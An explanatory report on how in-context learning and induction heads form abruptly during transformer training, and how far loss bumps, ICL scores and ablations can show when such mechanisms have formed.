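# Phase changes in training as signals that learning-to-learn mechanisms have formed

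## What is learning to learn, and why look for it during training?

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, is training that produces a model able to improve at new tasks from experience given as input, without changing its weights. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Until about 2019, developers who wanted a network to do something new almost always had to adjust them again. With a large language model, a user can instead put a few worked examples or a long document into the input, and the model does better on what follows. Models develop this ability during training without anyone programming it. In some cases it appears suddenly, within a small part of training, along with changes that developers can measure as training proceeds. The rest of this report examines how far developers can rely on those measurements.

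### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one given a probability of one twentieth has a loss of 3.0. During training, an optimisation procedure, usually a form of gradient descent, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The training-loss curve plots the average loss against the amount of training done.

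During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test later. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what those tests can show. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) saved 200 checkpoints of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, which made the shape of the large models' curves harder to judge.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds to the values in that list. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed from the current position with a "key" computed from each position up to that point. Positions with better matches receive a larger share of attention, and the head gathers information from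 each position in proportion to its share. If the current token is "Mr." and a head puts most of its attention on an earlier "Dursley", information about that name becomes available for the next prediction. A large model has thousands of heads, and training alone determines what each does.

Researchers find out what depends on a head by disabling it and measuring the model again, a procedure called ablation. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero, which they likened to knocking out a gene. If predictions of some kind get worse, they depended on the head. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

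### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task or at prediction as it receives more input, with its weights fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training, which changes the weights over a great many texts. The inner loop is in-context learning, which happens within a single text. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the inner algorithm may have a different learning rate, a different way of updating, or biases that the outer one lacks. A developer who understands gradient descent perfectly may therefore still not know how the resulting model learns from a prompt.

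Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of new cases a model completes correctly when the prompt contains some worked examples of the task. Brown and colleagues used this measure, typically with 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

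Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, how much the loss falls from earlier to later positions in a text. Their in-context learning score is the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. If the later loss is subtracted from the earlier one, a score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices did not change their conclusions. Papers differ on the sign and the positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, counts better prediction later in the text as positive and, for some comparisons, averages the early loss over positions 40 to 60.

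The score is convenient to compute at every checkpoint because it requires no choice of task, but it mixes many abilities. A model can predict the 500th token better because it has picked up the document's language, its topic or the names of its characters, and none of these involves working out a rule from examples. Because the score is a difference, a weak model and a strong one can also have the same value. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen (2024) treats few-shot learning as one part of a wide range, and counts any sequence task in which context non-trivially lowers the loss as eliciting in-context learning of some kind. That is a reasonable use of the term, but evidence of in-context learning in this broad sense does not show whether a model can learn a task from examples.

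### Learning a task and recognising one

Even good few-shot accuracy is ambiguous. The model may have learned to learn, which means it can pick up a new task, or it may be recognising from the input which already learned task is being posed, which is called task identification.

An example from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, shows the difference between recognising a task and learning it from examples. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unmarked review. If an experimenter assigns the marks at random, the pairing of reviews with marks carries no information, so a model that still classifies the last review correctly must have recognised sentiment classification, a task familiar from training. If the experimenter instead marks the reviews correctly but with arbitrary symbols, such as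 0 and 1, and chooses their meanings afresh for each prompt, the model can learn which symbol means which only from the examples.

The separation is not perfect. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may succeed with arbitrary symbols by mapping them onto a concept it already has, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. But some evidence suggests that the distinction corresponds to something inside the models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing one group of attention heads made task recognition collapse, while removing another group mainly reduced accuracy.

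Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, consider functions that take a set of labelled examples and a new input and return a prediction. They count such a function as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve with more examples. Meta-learning then means searching for such functions by training. To tell general learning from task identification, they test whether the improvement extends to tasks significantly different from those in training. Some authors also use "meta-learning" for methods that make a few quick changes to the weights for each new task.

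### How a learner can arise without a plan

The next-token prediction loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the next token. It has no explicit term that rewards learning to learn, but Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that in-context learning follows from this objective.

Their argument starts from the fact that the loss over a whole text is the sum of the losses at its positions. If c(n) is the model's average loss at position n, and h(n) is the average uncertainty an ideal predictor would still have about that token given all the preceding ones, then c(n) ≥ h(n), because no model can do better than the ideal. Successful training pushes each c(n) down towards h(n). If the statistics of the data do not depend on position, additional context cannot increase the remaining uncertainty, so h(n + 1) ≤ h(n). A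 model near the minimum of the loss must therefore predict later tokens at least as well as earlier ones on average, and better wherever the additional context holds useful information.

For example, each training sequence could record the flips of a single coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. A model that always predicts the average bias of the bag does poorly on most sequences. A model achieves the lowest loss by keeping track of the heads so far and adjusting its estimate of the coin accordingly, which amounts to learning about the coin from input. For a large bag with evenly spread biases, Riechers and colleagues calculate that the avoidable part of the uncertainty is about 1/(2n) nats after a large number of flips n, so it halves each time the number of flips doubles. Transformers that they trained on such data closely followed the predicted behaviour.

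So an ability can be predictable even if nobody planned it. However, the proof applies only to inputs that resemble the training data, and only to a model at the end of successful training. It does not establish when the ability appears during training, or whether it appears gradually.

Nothing in the argument is specific to language, so it may also apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a reward instead of a prediction loss. In a racing game, for example, an agent might receive a reward of one for reaching the finish, discounted so that arriving sooner earns more. If the tracks differ in grip and the agent receives no direct information about it, an agent that brakes gently in the first bend and adjusts its driving to the result will finish sooner, on average, than one that drives the same way everywhere. The reward therefore favours an agent that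 learns, even though it is given only for finishing. This is only an analogy, since the proof concerns prediction and an agent may collect plenty of reward without adapting. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observe that large models and generalist agents increasingly display abilities that researchers previously had to engineer through special training schemes, but add that it remains difficult to assess how far these abilities are genuine meta-learning.

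### Why a developer would want to know

Once a model learns from its input, it is harder to predict from its weights and training data what it will do after a long session. Olsson and colleagues list this among their safety concerns, and note that it applies even if the model only locates behaviour it already had, because that behaviour may be unwanted in the new setting.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' stated positions can shift without any change to their weights. They asked models for their position on a question, let text accumulate in the input, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted by 54.7%. Grok 4's positions on political questions shifted by 27.2% after it read long texts, with no attempt at persuasion. The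 models' choices of tools and actions also shifted, by 40.6% and 23.3% in the same two settings.

These results show that input alone can change positions a developer might have considered settled. They are weaker evidence that better in-context learning causes the change. Geng and colleagues attribute the small shifts of two open-weight models after reading to a limited ability to learn from long contexts. But one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted by 12.2%, nearly as much as GPT-5, which shifted by 13.5% in the same condition.

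Developers test models during training as well as after it, so it matters when a learning mechanism forms. Barez and colleagues point out that tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model if a small amount of further training can produce a new capability. Before the mechanism forms, a model may behave much the same after a long input as after a short one, but by the next checkpoint its behavior may depend on input length. A detector is a measurement repeated at each checkpoint to register when a learning mechanism has formed. It would show developers when earlier test results are out of date and when to start testing with long inputs.

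### What counts as a phase change

The hoped-for detector would rely on phase changes, which are changes in a model's behaviour or internal structure that take up a small part of training, with slower change before and after. Anyone claiming that a phase change has occurred has to say what was measured, because the same run can look abrupt by one measure and smooth by another. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 80% to 95%. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 60%. Barez and colleagues stress that behaviour and internal structure can also change at different times. An ability may appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it has been forming gradually.

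Training curves in this research often show loss bumps and plateaus. A loss bump is a short stretch of training in which the loss falls visibly faster than just before and after. A plateau is a long stretch in which the loss, or an agent's reward, barely changes.

The term "phase change" comes from physics, and Olsson and colleagues compare these changes in training to melting ice, though the likeness is loose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a warning from the physicist Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so the term is a metaphor for a qualitative change in how training proceeds. Training has no equivalent of a melting point that one could look up in advance, and how short a change must be to qualify is a matter of judgement.

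One way a detector built on phase changes can fail is by missing a signal, when a new mechanism forms but the monitored measure doesn't visibly change. This happens easily with the overall loss, which averages over everything the model predicts. A mechanism that cuts the loss by 5 nats on one token in ten thousand lowers the average by 0.0005 nats. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against treating a smooth loss curve as evidence that no transition took place.

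A spurious signal is an abrupt change in the monitored measure that occurs without a new mechanism forming. A change to the training settings can cause one. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, partway through training their small models, and every loss curve deviated slightly at that step. The curve alone would not have revealed the cause. Ruling out such cases requires a record of the training settings and evidence from inside the model. Researchers have collected the most internal evidence for a mechanism called the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

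## Which signals appeared together when language models acquired induction heads?

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues first described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after working out from the weights how very small transformers make their predictions. In the follow-up study, Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured models throughout training and found that induction heads formed within a short window, during which three other measurements changed abruptly. The idea that developers might detect a learning mechanism from training curves comes from this result.

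### How two heads complete a repeated phrase

If each word in the text "Ms Okafor phoned. Then Ms" is one token, the likely next token is "Okafor". General statistics about which words follow "Ms" help little, because thousands of surnames can follow it. Two attention heads in different layers can predict "Okafor" from the text itself.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information from there. At "Okafor", it adds a record to the stored list of numbers that the preceding token was "Ms". At the second "Ms", the induction head, which is in a later layer, computes a query that matches keys containing this record. The key at "Okafor" contains it, so the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability that the next token is "Okafor". Neither head can make this prediction alone, which may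 help explain why the ability appears abruptly.

The rule works for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. If the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

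Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the account in a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues. His group replaced each head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version and compared the result with ablating the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. A simple matching rule recovered about 65% for the induction head. Extending the rule to cover matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which still leaves out part of what the induction head does.

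Some models achieve the same result differently. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues found evidence that the earlier head attends from the second "Ms" back to the first and copies its position, and the later head then attends to the position right after it.

### Why one layer is not enough

An attention head compares only what the model has stored at two positions. In the first layer, the model has stored nothing at "Okafor" except that token and perhaps its position, so the key cannot reflect that "Ms" came before it. One-layer models therefore rely on a cruder kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of an earlier word wherever the training data's statistics make it plausible. If "Ralph" has occurred and the current token is the fragment "R", such a head makes "alph" more likely. This works only for combinations the model learned in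 training, whereas an induction head can repeat a name that never appeared in the training data.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of n tokens only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the list of numbers at each position, and p is the number of bits used for each number. A two-layer transformer can solve it with h and m held constant while p grows with the logarithm of n.

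The proof treats attention as a problem of sending messages. Suppose Alice knows half the tokens, which encode k arbitrary bits, and Bob knows the other half, which determine which of those bits is the correct answer. Because each head in a single layer outputs a weighted average over positions, Alice can summarise her share of these averages in a message of roughly h × m × p bits, and Bob can work out the model's answer from it. But a message that lets Bob recover any one of k bits must be at least k bits long, so a model that is too small must fail on some inputs.

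The theorem does not rule out that a wide one-layer model could solve the task on texts of ordinary length. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per position. Multiplying these together at 16 bits per number gives about 147,000, far above the models' maximum input of 8,192 tokens. However, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, provide some evidence that training usually does not find a one-layer solution. They trained small transformers on random sequences in which a repeated token always had the same successor. A standard one-layer model had difficulty learning the rule, while a two-layer model learned it perfectly.

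### The four signals

The most visible signal is the loss bump, which despite its name is a brief period when the loss falls faster. A training-loss curve normally flattens as training proceeds, and Olsson and colleagues report that the bump was the only part of training where the curve departed from this shape. Because the curve averages over all the model's predictions, a visible bump means that a great many predictions changed, or that some changed enormously.

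Another signal is a jump in the in-context learning score (ICL score), defined here as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Suppose these losses are 3.40 and 3.28 nats at one checkpoint, and 3.10 and 2.70 at a later one. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.40. This increase of 0.28 is the difference between the model's improvements at the two positions, 0.30 nats at the 50th token and 0.58 at the 500th. Olsson and colleagues computed the score from the same 10,000 texts at each checkpoint.

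The prefix-matching score applies to a single attention head. An experimenter draws n random tokens and repeats the sequence, so that the token at position i in the second copy also occurred at position i − n. An induction head should attend to the position after that earlier occurrence, i − n + 1. If a(i, j) is the share of attention that the head pays from position i to position j, the score is

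PS = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n.

This version comes from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), which uses 50 random tokens. At position 60, for example, the score counts the attention paid to position 11. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far scores about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaged over ten such sequences.

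The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, which they measure with a separate copying score. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but lowered the probability of the token they attended to. A monitor that used the prefix-matching score alone would count these as induction heads.

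The last signal is a turn in the path of the model's per-token losses. Olsson and colleagues chose one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on each token at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and training traces a path through it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points vary most, and plotting the first two shows the path in two dimensions. The path runs roughly straight while training keeps improving the same kinds of prediction. A sharp turn means a different set of predictions has started to change. The plot does not show changes outside these two directions.

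### One window early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, training each one once. The small ones had one to six layers and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. Some had only attention layers, while others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. Six larger models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The remaining models used a different dataset or a modified architecture.

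In every model with more than one layer, the four signals appeared together. Olsson and colleagues place them between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, a window that is perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models. In that window, the ICL score rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly, the loss curve showed its bump, and the path of per-token losses turned. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no bump or turn, and their ICL scores never rose much.

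The window's limits are approximate. Olsson and colleagues chose it from the rate of change of the ICL score, so the evidence is that the other three signals appeared in the same window. They also give a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models, and Aoyama and colleagues cite other work in which induction heads formed between 64 million and 2 billion tokens.

Timing is much less certain in the larger models because the number of training steps doubled from each checkpoint to the next. In the four smallest of these six models, only one checkpoint, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. The signals changed between the same few checkpoints, but the change could have taken up the whole interval or only a small part of it.

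Individual predictions changed as the circuit would lead one to expect. Olsson and colleagues compared losses before and after the window on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A mechanism that predicts earlier word pairs will recur explains that mistake, whereas a general improvement in the model's knowledge of English would not. Olsson and colleagues offer this single passage as an illustration.

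After the window, the models also made better use of longer contexts. Their predictions kept improving beyond about the 50th token of a text, the point where improvement had largely stopped before.

### A score that stayed flat

After the window, the ICL score stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training. It was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this strange because larger models usually do better. The larger models predicted tokens better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Over later tokens, the loss fell by a similar amount in models of all sizes.

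In-context learning can therefore keep developing while the score stays flat. The loss at the 50th token continues to fall during training, and a further 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain from a lower starting point. Olsson and colleagues accept that new mechanisms may have contributed later without changing the total. In the models of *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, the score declined during training instead of staying flat, because predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones. Developers can learn more from the score's jump than from its later level.

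### Checks for outside causes

Olsson and colleagues checked whether a change in the training settings could have produced the signals. Weight decay in the small models dropped at about 5 billion tokens, after their phase change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the start of the 1 to 3 billion range. But the one-layer models trained on the same schedule and showed none of the signals, so the schedule alone cannot have caused them.

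The order of the data is harder to rule out as a cause, because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order. An unusual stretch of text might have set off the change in all of them at a similar time. Olsson and colleagues repeated the small runs on a dataset of only internet books and saw the change develop in the same way, so a quirk of one dataset is an unlikely explanation. Still, agreement on timing among models that share a dataset is weaker evidence than agreement among independent runs.

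Aoyama and colleagues later provided some independent evidence by training new models, similar in design to GPT-2, on different web text. In their example run, the prefix-matching score rose abruptly at about the same point as the model's ability to complete repeated random sequences. They repeated six of their training configurations with three random seeds, and the point of change varied little between seeds. They measured only induction itself, so their results confirm that it forms abruptly but do not show whether the ICL score jumps with it.

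### Making induction possible in one layer

Signals that appear together may share a cause without one producing the others. To test whether induction heads produce the jump in the ICL score, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads would form more easily. If the heads do produce the jump, changing when they form should also change when the jump occurs.

A second layer is necessary only because the key at a position has to contain information about the token before it. The modified models supply this information directly, with what the study calls a smeared key. Each head replaces its key k(j) at position j with a mixture,

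s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1),

where s lies between 0 and 1 and training sets it separately for each head. When s is close to 0, the key at "Okafor" comes almost entirely from "Ms". A query from the second "Ms" then matches it without help from any earlier head.

One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and their in-context learning score rose as it had in deeper standard models. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through the change earlier than otherwise identical models with ordinary keys. The whole improvement in in-context learning shifted with the induction heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues had reasoned that part of it might come early and the rest at the usual time if induction heads were only one of several major causes.

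This is better evidence than the shared timing, but it covers only models with one or two layers. The modification lets every head match on the preceding token, so it would help any other mechanism that relies on such matching. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and leave open whether larger models also use others. Xu and colleagues later built a similar design that mixes neighbouring values (the information a head copies) as well as keys. One layer of it learned induction faster than two standard layers. They trained language models of up to 19 billion parameters with this design to improve performance, not to test what causes the phase change.

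Another intervention, in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), removed the incentive to learn induction by training models on a loss that excluded the tokens induction could predict. The usual phase changes did not appear. Prefix-matching scores were lower than in ordinary training but stayed above zero, so a modest score is weak evidence that a model has gone through the phase change.

### Removing heads one at a time

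The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head ablated, forcing the other heads to attend to the same positions as before. This isolates the information that a head contributes to predictions. It preserves the head's influence on where later heads attend, so ablating a previous-token head leaves the induction heads' attention intact.

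In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning, as measured by the ICL score, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head also tended to shift the per-token losses in the opposite direction to the phase change, as if partly undoing it. There were exceptions, including a head in a six-layer attention-only model that was not an induction head but whose removal had a similar effect. Olsson and colleagues could not explain it.

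Removing most of the other heads raised the ICL score. This probably happened because the damaged model predicted less well from general knowledge, so context could improve its predictions more. Although the model had become worse at prediction, a developer who saw only the score would conclude that it had become a better learner.

Ablations are easier to interpret in attention-only models, where the heads' contributions very nearly add up to the prediction. MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads, so removing one head may disturb an MLP layer without revealing what the head normally does. No ablations were run on the six larger models. The computation needed for a full set grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model with 13 billion parameters would need about ten thousand times as much as one with 13 million.

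### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and their evidence that these heads account for most of it.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
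| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Part of the evidence for large models comes from examples of heads that do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens also attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another, with a score of 0.94, handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, just before the model predicts the number, this head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These examples show that an induction head can take part in tasks that resemble few-shot learning. However, they were hand-picked and do not show how much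 of a large model's ability depends on such heads, which later researchers dispute.

The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads are one example of such a combination. If the explanation is right, other mechanisms built from several heads may form at the same time, and the same four signals would appear. Large models have many more heads to build such mechanisms from, so above some size these mechanisms could account for more of the jump in the ICL score than induction heads do.

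## Why does the mechanism form abruptly?

An induction circuit needs a previous-token head, a matching step in a later layer and an output that favours the retrieved token. Each part barely improves the model's predictions until the others exist. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the loss, so at first it barely adjusts the weights behind any of the three parts. As one part improves, improving the others lowers the loss more, so all three develop faster. The loss therefore plateaus and then drops suddenly.

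### A worked example

The effect already appears in a model with only three weights, a, b and c. Suppose its loss is

L = ½ × (1 − abc)²,

so that training succeeds when the product of the weights reaches 1. If training proceeds in very small steps, a grows at the rate bc × (1 − abc), and the rates for b and c have the same form. When all three weights start at 0.01, bc is only 0.0001. By the time they reach 0.1, bc is 0.01, and each weight grows about a hundred times as fast as it did at the start.

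| Training time | Each weight | Product abc | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 100% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 98 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 99 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1% |

About four fifths of the fall in loss happens in the last 2% of the run, although the training rule never changes. At time 90 the weights are ten times their starting size, but the loss has barely changed. The delay before the loss falls depends mostly on the initial weights, and halving them to 0.005 roughly doubles it.

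The plateau is shorter if some of the parts are already in place. With c fixed at 1, the product reaches 0.9 after 5.7 units of time. With both b and c fixed at 1, it reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units, and there is no plateau.

If all three weights were exactly zero, every gradient would be zero and training would never start, even though raising the three together would lower the loss. The model would be at a saddle point, where the loss is locally flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. A model with small random starting weights begins near such a point.

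### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, analysed a version of this example that uses vectors instead of single numbers, then tested whether a transformer behaves the same way. They trained two-layer attention-only models on inputs that showed two labelled handwritten characters and then repeated one of them without its label, which the model had to give. Labels changed at random between inputs, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, with the model choosing between the two labels in the input, and then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

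Singh and colleagues repeated the training while "clamping" parts of the circuit, which means fixing a part's activity at the correct values from the start and letting the model learn the rest. Unlike ablation, clamping can show how parts affect each other's development.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
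| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the unclamped curve |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying the label | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Previous-token head and matching | Small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential |

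Matching and copying each formed more or less smoothly when the other parts of the mechanism were already in place. The abrupt drop in loss returned whenever the model had to learn more than one part. Earlier researchers suspected that the previous-token head and the matching step delayed each other's formation, but mostly assumed that copying was easy to learn.

Singh and colleagues also used clamping to find which part of the mechanism causes a delay. Increasing the number of characters delayed the drop in loss because matching took longer to learn, while copying was no harder. Increasing the number of labels made copying much harder but did not slow the learning of matching. The full loss curve looks much the same in both cases. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

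### Simpler strategies on the plateau

A model on a plateau has usually learned some simpler strategy, like the guess between two labels above. The simpler strategy can speed up or delay learning the better one, depending on the task.

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023), transformers were given eight labelled items and a target to label, with 32 possible labels. They slowly learned to choose any one of the labels in the input, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Induction heads formed after that, and accuracy jumped.

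Reddy then reduced the circuit to three strengths: attention to the previous token, matching, and the output classifier's response to a retrieved label. Each acts through a softmax, the function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1, and the three are nested inside one another. When all three strengths are zero, only the classifier's has a gradient, with size

(L − N) / (L × (2N + 1)),

where L is the number of possible labels and N the number of labelled items in the input. For 32 labels and eight items this is 0.044. The classifier therefore improves slowly until the loss reaches what Reddy calls a cliff, where the two attention strengths grow rapidly.

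If L equals N, the gradient is zero, because every label is in the input and limiting guesses to those labels gains nothing. Reddy tested this condition with six random seeds on a simplified network that was little more than an induction head and a classifier. Two runs found the in-context solution, and the other four slowly reached a worse one. The full transformer also learned the in-context solution reliably when L was larger than N, but not when they were equal.

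*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) found the opposite effect. It used Markov chains, in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it, and drew a new chain for every sequence. A good predictor has to count which tokens followed the current one earlier in the sequence. With two possible tokens, if B has followed A seven times out of eight, the best estimate of the probability of B after A is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%. A predictor that only counts how often each token occurs might estimate 50%.

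Two-layer transformers went through three stages on this task. They first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then used single-token frequencies, and after a long plateau switched rapidly to the statistics of token pairs. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token frequencies were uninformative, the models learned the pair statistics much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of data.

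Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model, without softmax and with a different loss function, suggests why. In their proof, after one step of gradient descent, the later layer has begun to match tokens correctly, but the earlier layer favours the current position over the previous one. That combination is close to the single-token strategy. The earlier layer favours the previous position only after another step. The calculation also predicts extra attention to positions three, five or seven tokens back, and they observed the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the drop.

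Reddy's result probably only appears to conflict with this one. Guessing among the labels trains the output classifier, which the induction head also needs, while counting single tokens trains the earlier layer to attend to the wrong positions.

### Three directions out of thousands

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that only 19 quantities govern how the mechanism forms in a simplified transformer, because training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions. The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. Its input is a list of N item–label pairs followed by one of the items, and it must return that item's label. If each item is a list of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 when D is 64, but the number of directions stays at 19 however large D and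 N are.

The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step averages over every possible input, and that rotating the vectors for items, labels or positions leaves the data's distribution unchanged. If a rotation does not change the distribution, it cannot change the average gradient. The only matrices that stay the same under all such rotations are multiples of the identity matrix and of one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's, so the gradient must consist of blocks of this form. The weights fit this pattern at zero, and each training step preserves it. This leaves three adjustable numbers in the earlier layer, 12 in the later layer and four in the output.

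In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches, and the third outputs the retrieved label. Together they make up an induction head. Muşat and colleagues then trained the model with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The loss curve was nearly the same and the drop came slightly earlier, so the induction head can form without them.

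For this three-number model, Muşat and colleagues proved how long the induction head takes to form. They also assumed, among other things, that all the vectors are at right angles to each other and that the final item always belongs to the last pair. They counted a number as emerged when it first passed ½.

The output emerges first, after a time proportional to N, the number of pairs in the context. Untrained attention averages everything in the context, and the correct label makes up roughly 1/N of that average, which gives the output a weak but useful gradient. Matching emerges next. Its gradient also depends on the item that the untrained earlier layer retrieves, which dilutes the signal by another factor of N and makes the gradient of order 1/N². Attention to the previous token emerges last, but quickly, because by then the rest of the circuit can use it. The total training time therefore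 grows as N² for long contexts, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. The circuit forms in the reverse of the order in which it processes information, which agrees with the early growth of the classifier in Reddy's model and of the later layer in Edelman and colleagues' analysis.

In a follow-up, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to attention models with several heads and layers, and to a family of tasks that includes longer patterns and chains of lookups. They proved that weights that start in a certain low-dimensional region never leave it. They also observed, but did not prove, that weights starting elsewhere move towards that region. When several circuits could solve a task, the starting weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

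### What ends the plateau

A saddle point explains why training slows down, but not why training reliably leaves the saddle in the right direction. When the loss depends on the product of two strengths, making both negative lowers the loss as much as making both positive. In an attention head, however, a negative strength reduces attention to the useful position.

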